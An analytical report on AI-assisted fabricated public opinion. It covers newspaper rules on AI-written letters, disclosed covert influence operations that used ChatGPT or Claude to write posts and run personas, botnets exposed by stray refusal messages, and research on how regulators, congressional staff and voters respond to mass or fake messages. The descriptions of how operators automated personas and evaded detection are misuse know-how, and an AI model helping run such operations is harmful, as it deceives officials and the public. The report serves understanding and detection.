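After the Journal defended Druckenmiller, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American papers whether they would do the same. None of those who replied would accept an AI-written piece, according to Abu-Fadel. USA Today allows AI only for spelling and grammar checks, while the Los Angeles Times also allows it for research. The Journal forbids its opinion staff to let AI draft anything. In a column quoted by Talking Biz News' *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, Gigot explained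 that he treats outside contributors differently because they aren't professional writers.

The bans are difficult to enforce. The Denver Post screens letters and columns with a detector, but its editorial page editor, Megan Schrader, is certain the paper has unknowingly published AI-written material. Helen Jung of the Oregonian doesn't find detectors especially reliable. She also thinks it would be hard to forbid ordinary people to polish their letters with AI when newspapers print officials' pieces that their staff wrote. She would not let AI produce the argument or the draft, however.

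Small papers have had to make similar rules for readers' letters. Under the guidelines in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Last call for election letters* (2024), writers may quote AI like any other source if they credit it, but they may not pass its words off as their own. The paper also bars form letters from organised campaigns and asks for a phone number.

The East Hampton Star, a Long Island weekly, prints nearly every letter it receives. After three detectors rated one wordy letter 100% AI in February 2026, the paper's first response was to ask writers to follow an honour code, according to its piece *A.I. in the Letters* (2026). By May, one writer insisted that a letter was her own work because she had given the AI her own notes. The paper's column *A.I. Honor System* (2026) also reported inconsistent results from detectors, with some rating a text 100% AI and others 30%.

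By June the editor was running suspect letters through several detectors. If any of them rated a letter more than a quarter AI-generated, he asked the writer for an original version, as he explained in *A.I. Is Plagiarism* (2026). Acting on a flag from any one detector increases false accusations. If three detectors each wrongly flagged a different 1% of the 9,800 human letters in the earlier example, they would flag 294 human letters, more than the 200 that a machine had written. The Star limits the harm by testing only letters that already look suspicious and letting writers submit another version.

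The new rules would do little to stop a careful fabricator. The Star's editor says he can do nothing about letters that follow shared talking points, even in the same order, as long as the wording is unique. A sponsor could get unique wording from a language model and have people rewrite it in their own words, or hire writers and avoid AI. The editor would still have to phone the person named on a letter to find out whether they had agreed to it.

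## Records of fake accounts and content farms that use AI

Most of what the public knows about networks of fake accounts comes from investigators, because nobody can phone the people behind thousands of social media accounts the way an editor can phone the writer of a letter. What investigators can see depends on where they work.

The companies that run language models can read what their customers typed and what the model wrote. They can't see what people do with another company's model or with an open one on their own computers, and they have to search the web to find where the text was posted. Platforms such as Facebook can see the accounts and how people log in to them, but not which program wrote the posts. Both kinds of company choose which cases to publish. Academics and journalists see only what is public, so they mostly find operations that made a mistake or had documents leaked.

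### How OpenAI grades reach

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It commonly grades them on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before he joined the company as an investigator. The scale has six categories:

1. The content stays on one platform and within one community.
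2. It reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people repeat it or respond to it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Nimmo's scale measures how far content travels, not how many people read or believed it. An article on one regional news site can be rated Category 4 even if hardly anyone opens it, while a post that 150,000 people see may be rated lower. He designed the scale for public posts, and it fits private letters badly. Ten thousand fabricated letters to a regulator would presumably be rated Category 1 until the regulator acted on them, and Category 6 after that.

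### Disclosures from 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five operations run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operators had used its models to write short comments, longer articles, and names and biographies for fake accounts, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI thwarts 5 covert influence operations using AI models*. OpenAI rated none of them above Category 2.

The Israeli case is the easiest to check because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found the same operation on its own platforms. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts that it linked to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and left pro-Israel comments under posts by politicians and news organisations. Many of the comments were probably written by AI. About 500 accounts followed the operation's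 Facebook Pages and about 2,000 followed it on Instagram. Real users often replied that the comments were propaganda.

The New York Times later reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign for about $2 million and aimed it at members of Congress. The ministry denied this. If the campaign was meant for a few dozen legislators and their staff, follower counts are a poor measure of whether it worked.

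In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a more automated commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients with different political aims in several countries. The service used Claude to write posts and to decide when each persona should like, share or comment on a real user's post, a decision an employee would have made at a troll farm. It kept a file on each persona to keep its character consistent across platforms.

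The personas had contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. The service seemed to aim for steady, moderate commentary, so its clients may still have been satisfied.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases. One was a campaign, apparently from the Philippines, that posted bulk comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr on TikTok and Facebook.

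Other companies' figures are harder to interpret. Google reported in January 2025 that influence operators used its Gemini models mostly for research, translation and drafting, and that Iranians accounted for three-quarters of this use. The Iranian share may reflect how closely Google watches Iranian users as well as how active they are. Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries making fake content with AI in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024, but part of the increase may come from Microsoft searching harder.

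Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections of 2024. This is reassuring about false claims but has little bearing on fabricated opinion, because fact-checkers mostly rate claims rather than the people making them.

### Four operations from early 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes four operations in unusual detail. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere generated articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish, and at least the user in Pakistan had links to a for-hire business. Each fake account was supposed to post 20 times a day. At that rate, four or five accounts would post about as much in a day as Ludmila Savchuk wrote in one shift at the Internet Research Agency.

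Most of the comments appeared under the operation's own generated articles, so its personas were mostly praising one another. The exception was a set of complaints about Rolling Stone Argentina's coverage of Rudnev, which the accounts posted under the magazine's unrelated music items. One real user replied "eh????". The operation's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers and drew fewer than ten reactions per post. OpenAI still put the operation at the low end of Category 4, because regional news sites had published some of its articles.

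Another operation, probably Russian, used a single ChatGPT account to write about African politics for Facebook Pages that posed as local news outlets. The biggest Page had about 3,000 followers. The operation had more success with real news sites, which published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched that of a law student from St Petersburg.

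The third served Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Of the cases in these disclosures, it comes closest to an experiment. One of its users had ChatGPT write seven tweets at once, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views, and the account that posted it had 827 followers.

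OpenAI concluded that the number of followers mattered more than the use of AI. That seems right, but the larger account had about 725 times as many followers and more than 2,600 times as many views, so wording, timing or more active followers may also have helped. The comparison fits Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that distribution is the bottleneck.

In the fourth case, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. In October 2025 the same user asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included emails to Japanese politicians from fake accounts posing as foreign residents, similar to the fabricated letters that Kreps and Kriner sent to American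 legislators.

ChatGPT refused to help. Later that month the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports mentioned Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and memes on several sites, but no video with more than four views and no meme on the art site Pixiv with more than 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. It is unknown whether anyone sent the emails.

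### Fake Americans, borrowed experts and invented journalists

In June 2026 OpenAI described a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that posed as Americans from various backgrounds and criticised data centres and other AI infrastructure. *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) says that the people running the accounts wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese. They also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage activity on several platforms, according to the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Some personas, including supposed Chinese immigrants, encouraged a real influencer who was already criticising the United States.

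Many real Americans also dislike data centres, so the invented speakers were expressing a fairly common opinion. OpenAI builds data centres and benefits if critics of them look like foreign agents. That interest doesn't discredit the finding, but it is a reason not to apply it to real critics.

OpenAI reported that a related group of accounts posted about technology and tariffs, and that most of its posts drew little or no reaction. In another case, an account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers on X, far more than the rest of its operation. Somebody had created it in 2014 under another name, used it for three days and left it inactive until 2024. OpenAI thought it had probably been hijacked, in which case its followers had signed up to follow the original account.

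A Russian group that OpenAI exposed in August used the reputations of real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that none of them had ever heard of the institute.

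OpenAI published its most serious cases on 8 October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In one of them, the people behind Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. But the articles themselves often attracted few comments or shares, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

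The same Iranians generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. Across its 30 cases, OpenAI found that operations tended to reach further when they got into real media than when they relied on fake accounts. That is plausible, but the scale exaggerates the difference, because any operation published in a mainstream outlet is rated Category 4 by definition.

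The other October case is the first that OpenAI has placed in Category 5. Russian operators used a persona named Mia Clark to run a supposed think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. The operators said that in May 2026 they sent Peruvian schools a fake email from an education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

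The operation that received the highest rating began with an email that fooled some schools. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They also had it produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings, but NPR notes that such material was a minority of the work. In their reports, the operators took credit for events they had not caused, so their claims of success are unreliable without outside confirmation.

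The table covers six of the operations for which the companies gave the most detail.

| Operation | Apparent sponsor | Fake accounts or names | What the model did | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoic (2024) | An Israeli firm, reportedly paid by a ministry | 542 on Facebook and Instagram | Wrote comments, articles and biographies | About 2,500 followers on those platforms |
| Influence-for-hire service (2025) | A commercial service with several clients | More than 100 | Wrote posts and decided when to like, share or comment | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing viral |
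| Defence of Rudnev (2026) | Unknown; a for-hire business took part | Six Facebook Pages and an unknown number of commenters | Wrote articles and comments | A few hundred followers per Page; some articles on news sites |
| Rybar (2026) | Russian media network | At least six X and four Telegram accounts | Wrote and translated batches of posts | From 57 to more than 150,000 views per post in one batch |
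| Iranian journalists (2026) | Unknown, probably a for-hire business | Seven bylines, plus commenters | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments | Nearly 100 published articles; comments mostly ignored |
| Social Research Center (2026) | Russian group | One persona and a false think tank | Mostly wrote internal reports | Press coverage, official denials, one politician's response |

### Accounts that gave themselves away

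The best-known network found by outsiders was exposed because its operators didn't read what they posted. ChatGPT refuses some requests, and in early 2023 its refusals often began by stating that it was an AI language model. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts (*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, 2023).

Yang and Menczer checked a sample of 100 accounts from their collection by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people showing off something ChatGPT had written. The other 24 looked automated, and some of them kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer then identified all the accounts in their collection that linked to any of the three sites, 1,140 in total, and named them the fox8 botnet.

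Most of the accounts were more than seven years old. They had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of them from within the network. They posted selfies copied from other people's pages and mixed original tweets with replies and retweets. They were about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as accounts in a comparison group that had also tweeted about AI. Programs for recognising machine-written text could not reliably tell the accounts from people.

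The fox8 network mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so it fabricated enthusiasm for a product rather than a policy. The list of its accounts is surely incomplete, because the search could find only those that had posted a refusal by mistake, and not any others run by the same operator. The sample suggests that roughly 2,200 of the 9,112 accounts were automated, about twice as many as Yang and Menczer assigned to the network.

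Searching for AI refusal messages has become a less useful way to find fakes. Operators can filter out refusals, and a refusal can itself be fake. In 2024 a post on X that looked like an error message from a Russian bot running on ChatGPT spread widely. OpenAI investigated and found that a person had written it. The company said this hoax about AI had attracted more attention than the real operations in the same report.

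### A propaganda site before and after

Disclosures and operators' own mistakes show that they use language models, but seldom show how the models changed their operations. DCWeekly, a site with links to Russia that looked like a Washington news outlet, allows a rare before-and-after comparison. In September 2023 it switched from copying other outlets' articles to having an OpenAI model rewrite them. Some published articles still contained traces of the instructions, including remarks about the political slant the model had been asked to take.

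In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's articles from before and after the switch. Daily output more than doubled and the range of subjects widened. They also showed articles from both periods to American adults, who found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

The increase in volume is hard to explain without the model. The model's role in the change of subjects is less certain, because Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch and any news site would have covered different things that autumn. The finding about persuasion also slightly overstates the model's ability, since the earlier articles were mostly other journalists' work and the model only had to avoid making them worse.

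DCWeekly filled its site with hundreds of rewritten articles to look like a newspaper, much as Savchuk's non-political posts made her personas look like people. These articles would have drawn almost no attention on their own, but they gave cover to a few invented stories. In late 2023 the site carried a false claim that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. Members of Congress repeated the claim, which would put it at least in Category 5.

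### A company's files

In August 2025 two researchers at Vanderbilt University, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, described 399 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the documents, GoLaxy collects social media data, builds profiles of individuals and uses the Chinese model DeepSeek to write messages tailored to them, which realistic personas can deliver. It had worked to influence public opinion in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

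GoLaxy denied running such networks. The researchers found no evidence that it had used the profiles in a campaign against Americans, and some of the documents describe what the company hoped to sell. Such plans can go well beyond what has been done. The Rybar user whom OpenAI banned had drafted proposals for interference in Africa costing up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI could not find matching activity on the ground.

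Still, GoLaxy's files describe a system that a company like OpenAI would probably never have seen, because it ran on a Chinese model. If it works as described, it combines detailed knowledge of the target with a persona that lasts long enough to use it. The two were separate in the Zurich experiment on Reddit and in most of OpenAI's cases.

### News sites without reporters

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, has counted websites that publish mostly AI-generated news with little human oversight and without telling readers. It found 49 in May 2023 and more than 2,000 by October 2025. Stray error messages revealed many of the early ones, as they did with fox8, so both counts are minimums. Most of these sites exist to sell advertising, as Demand Media's did, but they use AI instead of freelancers.

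A few of these operations have a political purpose and need something from the public, such as quotes. The Wire by Acutus, an American site, published 94 articles through an automated process that drafted and reviewed them. The process also used bots with fake bylines to ask real people for quotes. According to the Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, one recipient found the questions loaded and forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI safety non-profit. A detector rated 69% of the site's articles as entirely machine-written.

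This site's reporters were invented, but the people they quoted could be real and sincere, whereas News-USA Today had quoted experts who did not exist. Readers would still get a false impression of public debate if the questions were slanted or the bots approached only one side. Tom's Hardware links the site to a super PAC (a type of political fund) associated with OpenAI. An outsider exposed the site. This illustrates a gap in company disclosures, because no company is well placed to investigate its own political allies.

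### The American midterms

Before the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026, Russian groups spread fabricated claims about Democratic candidates, AI-altered videos of celebrities and posts that imitated real news organisations, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Researchers who follow these groups told NPR that the tactics were familiar from earlier elections. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, also attributed a campaign to Russia, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

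Most of this was not fabricated public opinion in the usual sense, because nobody was posing as an ordinary voter. The celebrity videos come closest, since they attribute an opinion to a real person who never expressed it, much as the letter in Danna Oderman's name did. But they rely on one famous person instead of thousands of unknown people. They are also riskier for the sponsor, because a living celebrity can deny the video the same day.

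### How these operations differ from troll farms

Language models have reduced the work of writing. One ChatGPT user could supply articles and posts for Pages aimed at South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola, although a manager still sent corrections in Russian. But the Chinese police operation employed hundreds of people, and the Social Research Center hired local researchers. These organisations seem to have used AI to do more, or to reduce their staff's typing, rather than to replace them.

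The change is clearest in language. Marat Mindiyarov's English wasn't good enough for the Internet Research Agency's American department. Eleven years after Savchuk left the agency, Persian speakers were getting English articles past editors, and people writing to ChatGPT in Russian were publishing in Argentinian Spanish. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who also worked on the DCWeekly study, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

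Campaigns no longer have to repeat their wording, as the seven Rybar tweets show, but they still repeat links, memes and hashtags. The fox8 accounts linked to the same three sites, and the campaign against Takaichi reused its memes and a hashtag that it had to correct because the first version was awkward Japanese. A sponsor usually wants readers to visit a particular page or remember a particular phrase, so some repetition is still needed even when the text is newly generated.

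Fake accounts' replies have improved less than the technology would allow. The service that Anthropic exposed responded to real users' posts, and over a third of the fox8 accounts' tweets were replies. But the Rudnev operation mostly interacted with its own accounts, and none of these cases documents a persona winning a stranger's trust over months, which the forecast of AI swarms requires. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's assessment that its October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

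Reach has changed least. Most AI-assisted networks have had as much trouble finding readers as the Internet Research Agency did. Even the successes followed an old pattern. OpenAI compared the Iranian bylines to "Alice Donovan", a journalist whom a Russian campaign had invented by 2017, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### Would anyone know about the successes?

Johnson notes that few of the operations in OpenAI's reports rose above Category 1 or 2. This does not show that AI-assisted operations usually fail, because investigators may catch mainly the clumsy ones, and a skilled operation that fooled everyone would not be in any report.

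How much this matters depends on whether success makes exposure more or less likely. Suppose that 20 out of 100 operations reach a large audience and that investigators expose half of the 80 failures. If they expose only 2 of the successes, 5% of the exposed operations will have succeeded. If success attracts attention and they expose 18, the figure will be 31%. The true success rate is 20% in both situations, and nobody can tell from the exposed operations alone which one applies.

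Failed operations are probably easier to catch than successful ones. Operators who use ChatGPT let an American company read their plans, while more careful ones can use an open model, as the Chinese police apparently did. The operators of the fox8 accounts were careless too. The Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to save paperwork, and Linvill told NPR that this "helped get them caught".

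That case is the best support for the objection. Fact-checkers and governments had been responding to the operation's false stories since at least March 2026, when Lupa Media examined a video claiming that Ecuador was recruiting its citizens to fight against Russia. But nobody had tied the stories to this Russian group. If the operators had written their reports themselves, the quarrel over Bandera might still look like an ordinary one between Poles and Ukrainians.

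Sceptics reply that, at least on social media, a campaign that sways many people has to be seen by many people, including researchers, rival politicians and the platforms' own staff. It can hide its sponsor, as the Russians did, but people can still notice that an unfamiliar account has become influential or that a story is being widely shared. Large successes should therefore leave more traces than the 30 cases contain. This makes a big hidden success on the open web unlikely, though not a moderate one.

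The reply is much weaker for letters to officials, because only the recipients may ever read them. The Chinese plan to email Japanese politicians became known because its author asked ChatGPT for help.

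## Do fabricated opinions change decisions or attitudes?

A fabricated campaign might change what an official decides or what people believe. It might also make people trust genuine messages less, even if nobody believes the fake ones. Researchers can rarely measure these effects for messages they know to be fake, so much of the evidence comes from genuine campaigns and from the people who receive the mail.

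### How regulators respond to mass comments

The most detailed evidence about regulators concerns the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the working paper *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), the political scientist Steven Balla and his co-authors examined how the agency responded to mass comment campaigns. The version published in 2020 covers 1,049 campaigns in 22 rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The EPA's final rules generally did not include the changes commenters asked for, and were even less likely to include those that campaigns asked for.

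One of the co-authors described the earlier data in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019). The team compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and organisations. They recorded the requests each contained on five points, such as who the rule should cover and when it should take effect, and checked them against the changes the EPA made.

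| | Mass comment campaigns | Comments from companies and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Share the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references in the EPA's response | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The last row doesn't prove that long, technical comments persuaded the EPA. Supporters of regulation mostly campaigned for stricter rules, while companies wanted fewer requirements or later deadlines, and an extra six months may be easier to grant than a stricter rule. The EPA might also have made some of the changes without hearing from anyone, in which case both figures overstate the commenters' influence.

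Having more commenters did not seem to help at other agencies either. *When Will They Listen?* looks at rules with large economic effects and finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, but significantly less often when commenters wanted substantive changes. It made no difference whether several commenters raised the same issue.

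This is roughly what the law requires, because federal rulemaking isn't meant to be a vote. An agency has to consider the relevant points in the comments and justify its rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. The agency must answer a good objection whether one person or a million people raised it. If a statute requires a rule, the fact that a million people dislike it gives the agency no legal reason to abandon it. Legislators and elected boards answer to voters, so they can properly consider how many people are on each side. Large numbers of fabricated messages should therefore be more effective against them.

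Some people want regulators to consider the number of comments too. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, argues that agencies can learn from genuine mass comments what the public thinks about issues that never come up in an election. It says agencies shouldn't dismiss comments for using borrowed wording, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs. That seems fair, but an agency that took this advice would be easier to mislead with fabricated comments.

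Two official reactions to the net neutrality fraud reflect the same disagreement. ProMarket (2021) complained that New York's attorney general treated fake comments as corruption of the regulatory process, while the Administrative Conference of the United States treated them as a nuisance. The EPA results support the second view with respect to the content of rules, but they have no bearing on the harm to people whose names were stolen.

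Balla and his co-authors studied identical and nearly identical comments, but machine-written comments need not be so similar. Holm and Goodwin (2025) report in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that earlier research found individuals tend to submit mass comments with little new or specific information. A language model can easily add specifics. If it produces a good legal argument, the sponsor gains little by submitting it under a false name, because the agency would have to answer the same argument from the sponsor. Invented experience is more dangerous because an agency might reasonably give weight to a diabetic's account of losing Medicaid, which is worthless if the diabetic doesn't exist.

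### How legislators' staff weigh letters

Congressional staff have long distinguished between form letters and personal ones. When the Congressional Management Foundation asked them what would sway an undecided member, 44% said individually written letters sent by post would have "a lot" of influence, compared with 3% for identical form letters (*How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*).

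The foundation got similar answers about email. In a later survey of more than 250 staff, 19% said individualised emails had a lot of influence and another 69% said they had some, according to ClickZ's *Traditional Tops Social for Congressional Advocacy*. Only 1% said form emails or letters had a lot, according to RESULTS, an anti-poverty group. By 2017 the foundation had collected more than 1,200 responses over 12 years. In these, 92% said individualised emails had some or a lot of influence, almost the same as for visits in person (94%), the Justice Roundtable reports. Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* describes the same preference for personal messages in state legislative offices, many of which threw away mail from people outside the district.

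These figures reflect staff members' opinions about a hypothetical undecided politician, and staff have an obvious reason to say that constituents matter. The gap between the two kinds of letter is more believable than either figure alone, since a desire to flatter the public would presumably raise both.

Doubt about consent partly explains the gap. In the first of these surveys, half the staff believed that identical form messages were sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval, and another quarter weren't sure. Staff were using a letter's wording as a rough check on whether the constituent had really sent it. A language model defeats that check, so a sponsor once limited to the 1% category can now aim for the 92% category.

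Even people writing about the problem can confuse human and machine-generated letters. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* prints the openings of two letters against gun control from Kreps and Kriner's experiment, one by a student and one by GPT-3. A Brookings piece by Kreps and Kriner prints the same openings with the labels reversed, and it is probably correct because they ran the experiment.

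A fabricated letter can have some effect even if nobody believes it. LegBranch's *Managing constituent correspondence* describes a survey in which 95% of congressional offices recorded every letter and email they received, compared with 79% for phone calls. The offices' software logs emails automatically. Fabricated letters can therefore enter an office's records, and any counts staff draw from them, before anyone asks who sent them.

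Fewer people may be reading the letters. Congressional staff now use AI to sort constituent mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AI might be better than a tired intern at noticing that 500 letters make the same argument. But Perriello's staff caught the forged NAACP letters in 2009 because they read them and remembered another letter. An office that reads only a summary loses that chance to catch a forgery.

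### Why it is hard to credit a decision to a campaign

Sponsors who pay for letters usually also pay for other things, such as lobbyists and advertising, and they tend to do so when a decision is close and already in the news. If they win, any of these could be the reason. The South Coast air board, for example, rejected its gas heater rules after receiving 20,000 disputed emails, but it also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments, a threatened federal lawsuit and a meeting full of real opponents.

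Comparing many decisions gives only a partial answer. In *Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, part of a longer work on public pressure campaigns, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord hand-coded whether each lobbying coalition got what it wanted in a random sample of federal rules. He found little evidence that pressure campaigns directly made coalitions more successful.

An indirect effect is still possible. *Chapter 5 Conclusion* explains that coalitions with large campaigns also tend to have more members of Congress on their side, and that those coalitions win more often. The letters may have brought the members in, or the issue may have been important enough to attract both. Adjusting for congressional support would wrongly remove part of the campaign's effect in the first case, while not adjusting would overstate its effect in the second.

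Randomly choosing which legislators receive a campaign's letters would help separate the letters' effect from that of lobbying and genuine opposition, because both would be about equal in the two groups. Kreps and Kriner randomised the letters they sent, but they counted replies rather than votes. Repeating their experiment with votes as the outcome would mean trying to change the law with letters from people who don't exist, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve that.

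Some sponsors may not need to change a decision. The broadband industry, for example, wanted to give Pai "cover" for a repeal he had already proposed. If he would have gone ahead anyway, the comments didn't affect the outcome, but they could still have made the repeal easier to defend.

### The Russian accounts of 2016

The best-measured case of effects on ordinary citizens is the Internet Research Agency's campaign on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and picked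 out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

About 15 people, or 1% of the sample, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and 10% of the sample accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median feed contained no Russian posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the Russian posts mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

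Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the number of Russian posts in people's feeds and changes in their views on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted.

A study may find nothing because it was too small, so the researchers also calculated how large a relationship they could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could exclude anything above 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 6 points on a 100-point scale if answers had a standard deviation of 30. The study is therefore good evidence against a large shift among the people exposed, but weaker evidence against a shift of two or three points.

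The central estimate is that the Russian posts lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the three states that decided the election, by less than 0.8 points each, so the interval alone doesn't quite rule out an effect large enough to change the result. (The paper gives Wisconsin's 0.77 as his closest margin, but Michigan's was closer.) A better reason to doubt such an effect is that exposure was concentrated among committed Republicans.

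The study has other limits, most of which its authors point out:

- They could see which posts were available in a person's feed, but not which ones the person read.
- Nobody assigned the posts at random. The Russians chose their targets, and users chose whom to follow.
- The study covers posts on Twitter. It leaves out images and videos, other platforms and the hacking of emails. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content there.
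- With so much of the exposure falling on about 15 people, the results can't show what the same posts would have done to thousands of undecided voters.

The researchers also did not measure what people thought other Americans believed. Fake accounts might distort that impression first and change people's own opinions later or not at all. Fake comments did distort such impressions in Zerback and Töpfl's experiments.

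Bai, Voelkel and colleagues found in *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues* that machine-written messages can shift readers' attitudes. But most of the Americans in Eady's sample had hardly any Russian posts to read. The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that lasting, large-scale changes in opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

Better writing could still matter, because by election day between 75% and 80% of the exposure came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow. An operator using a model that wrote posts real people wanted to share could reach many more readers without buying more accounts.

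### Do people discount genuine letters?

Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which made them trust elections less. Simon and Altay worry that alarm over AI could have a similar effect. Similarly, a constituent who hears that politicians get thousands of machine-written emails might decide not to write, or a staff member might stop taking email seriously.

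Following up Kreps and Kriner's work, Schiff and colleagues planned an experiment to test the effect on constituents, but its results don't seem to be public. They planned to tell a random selection of American adults how language models can be used in political communication, then ask participants how effective they thought it was to email a representative and whether they intended to do so. Daniel Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2024 conference presentation of the project and a 2025 presentation on two experiments about generative AI and political outreach. As of April 2026, it listed no published article from either.

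Without those results, the evidence is indirect. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025) describes a 2025 survey of 1,001 American adults, in which 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. Neblo thinks the true figure is nearer one in seven, because people exaggerate how active they are. Among those who had not made contact, more than 40% believed that members don't care about their concerns, and about 35% thought members wouldn't change their minds. News about fake letters could strengthen these beliefs, but many people already held them for other reasons.

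Learning that AI was involved does not necessarily destroy trust. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people rated an article about a policy as less accurate when it carried an AI label, but the label had few wider effects. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested letters from legislators to constituents. People trusted AI-assisted replies more than standard generic ones, especially if a human had helped, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*. A constituent may be glad of any reply that answers her question, but a legislator who receives an AI-written letter has to worry about whether a real constituent is behind it.

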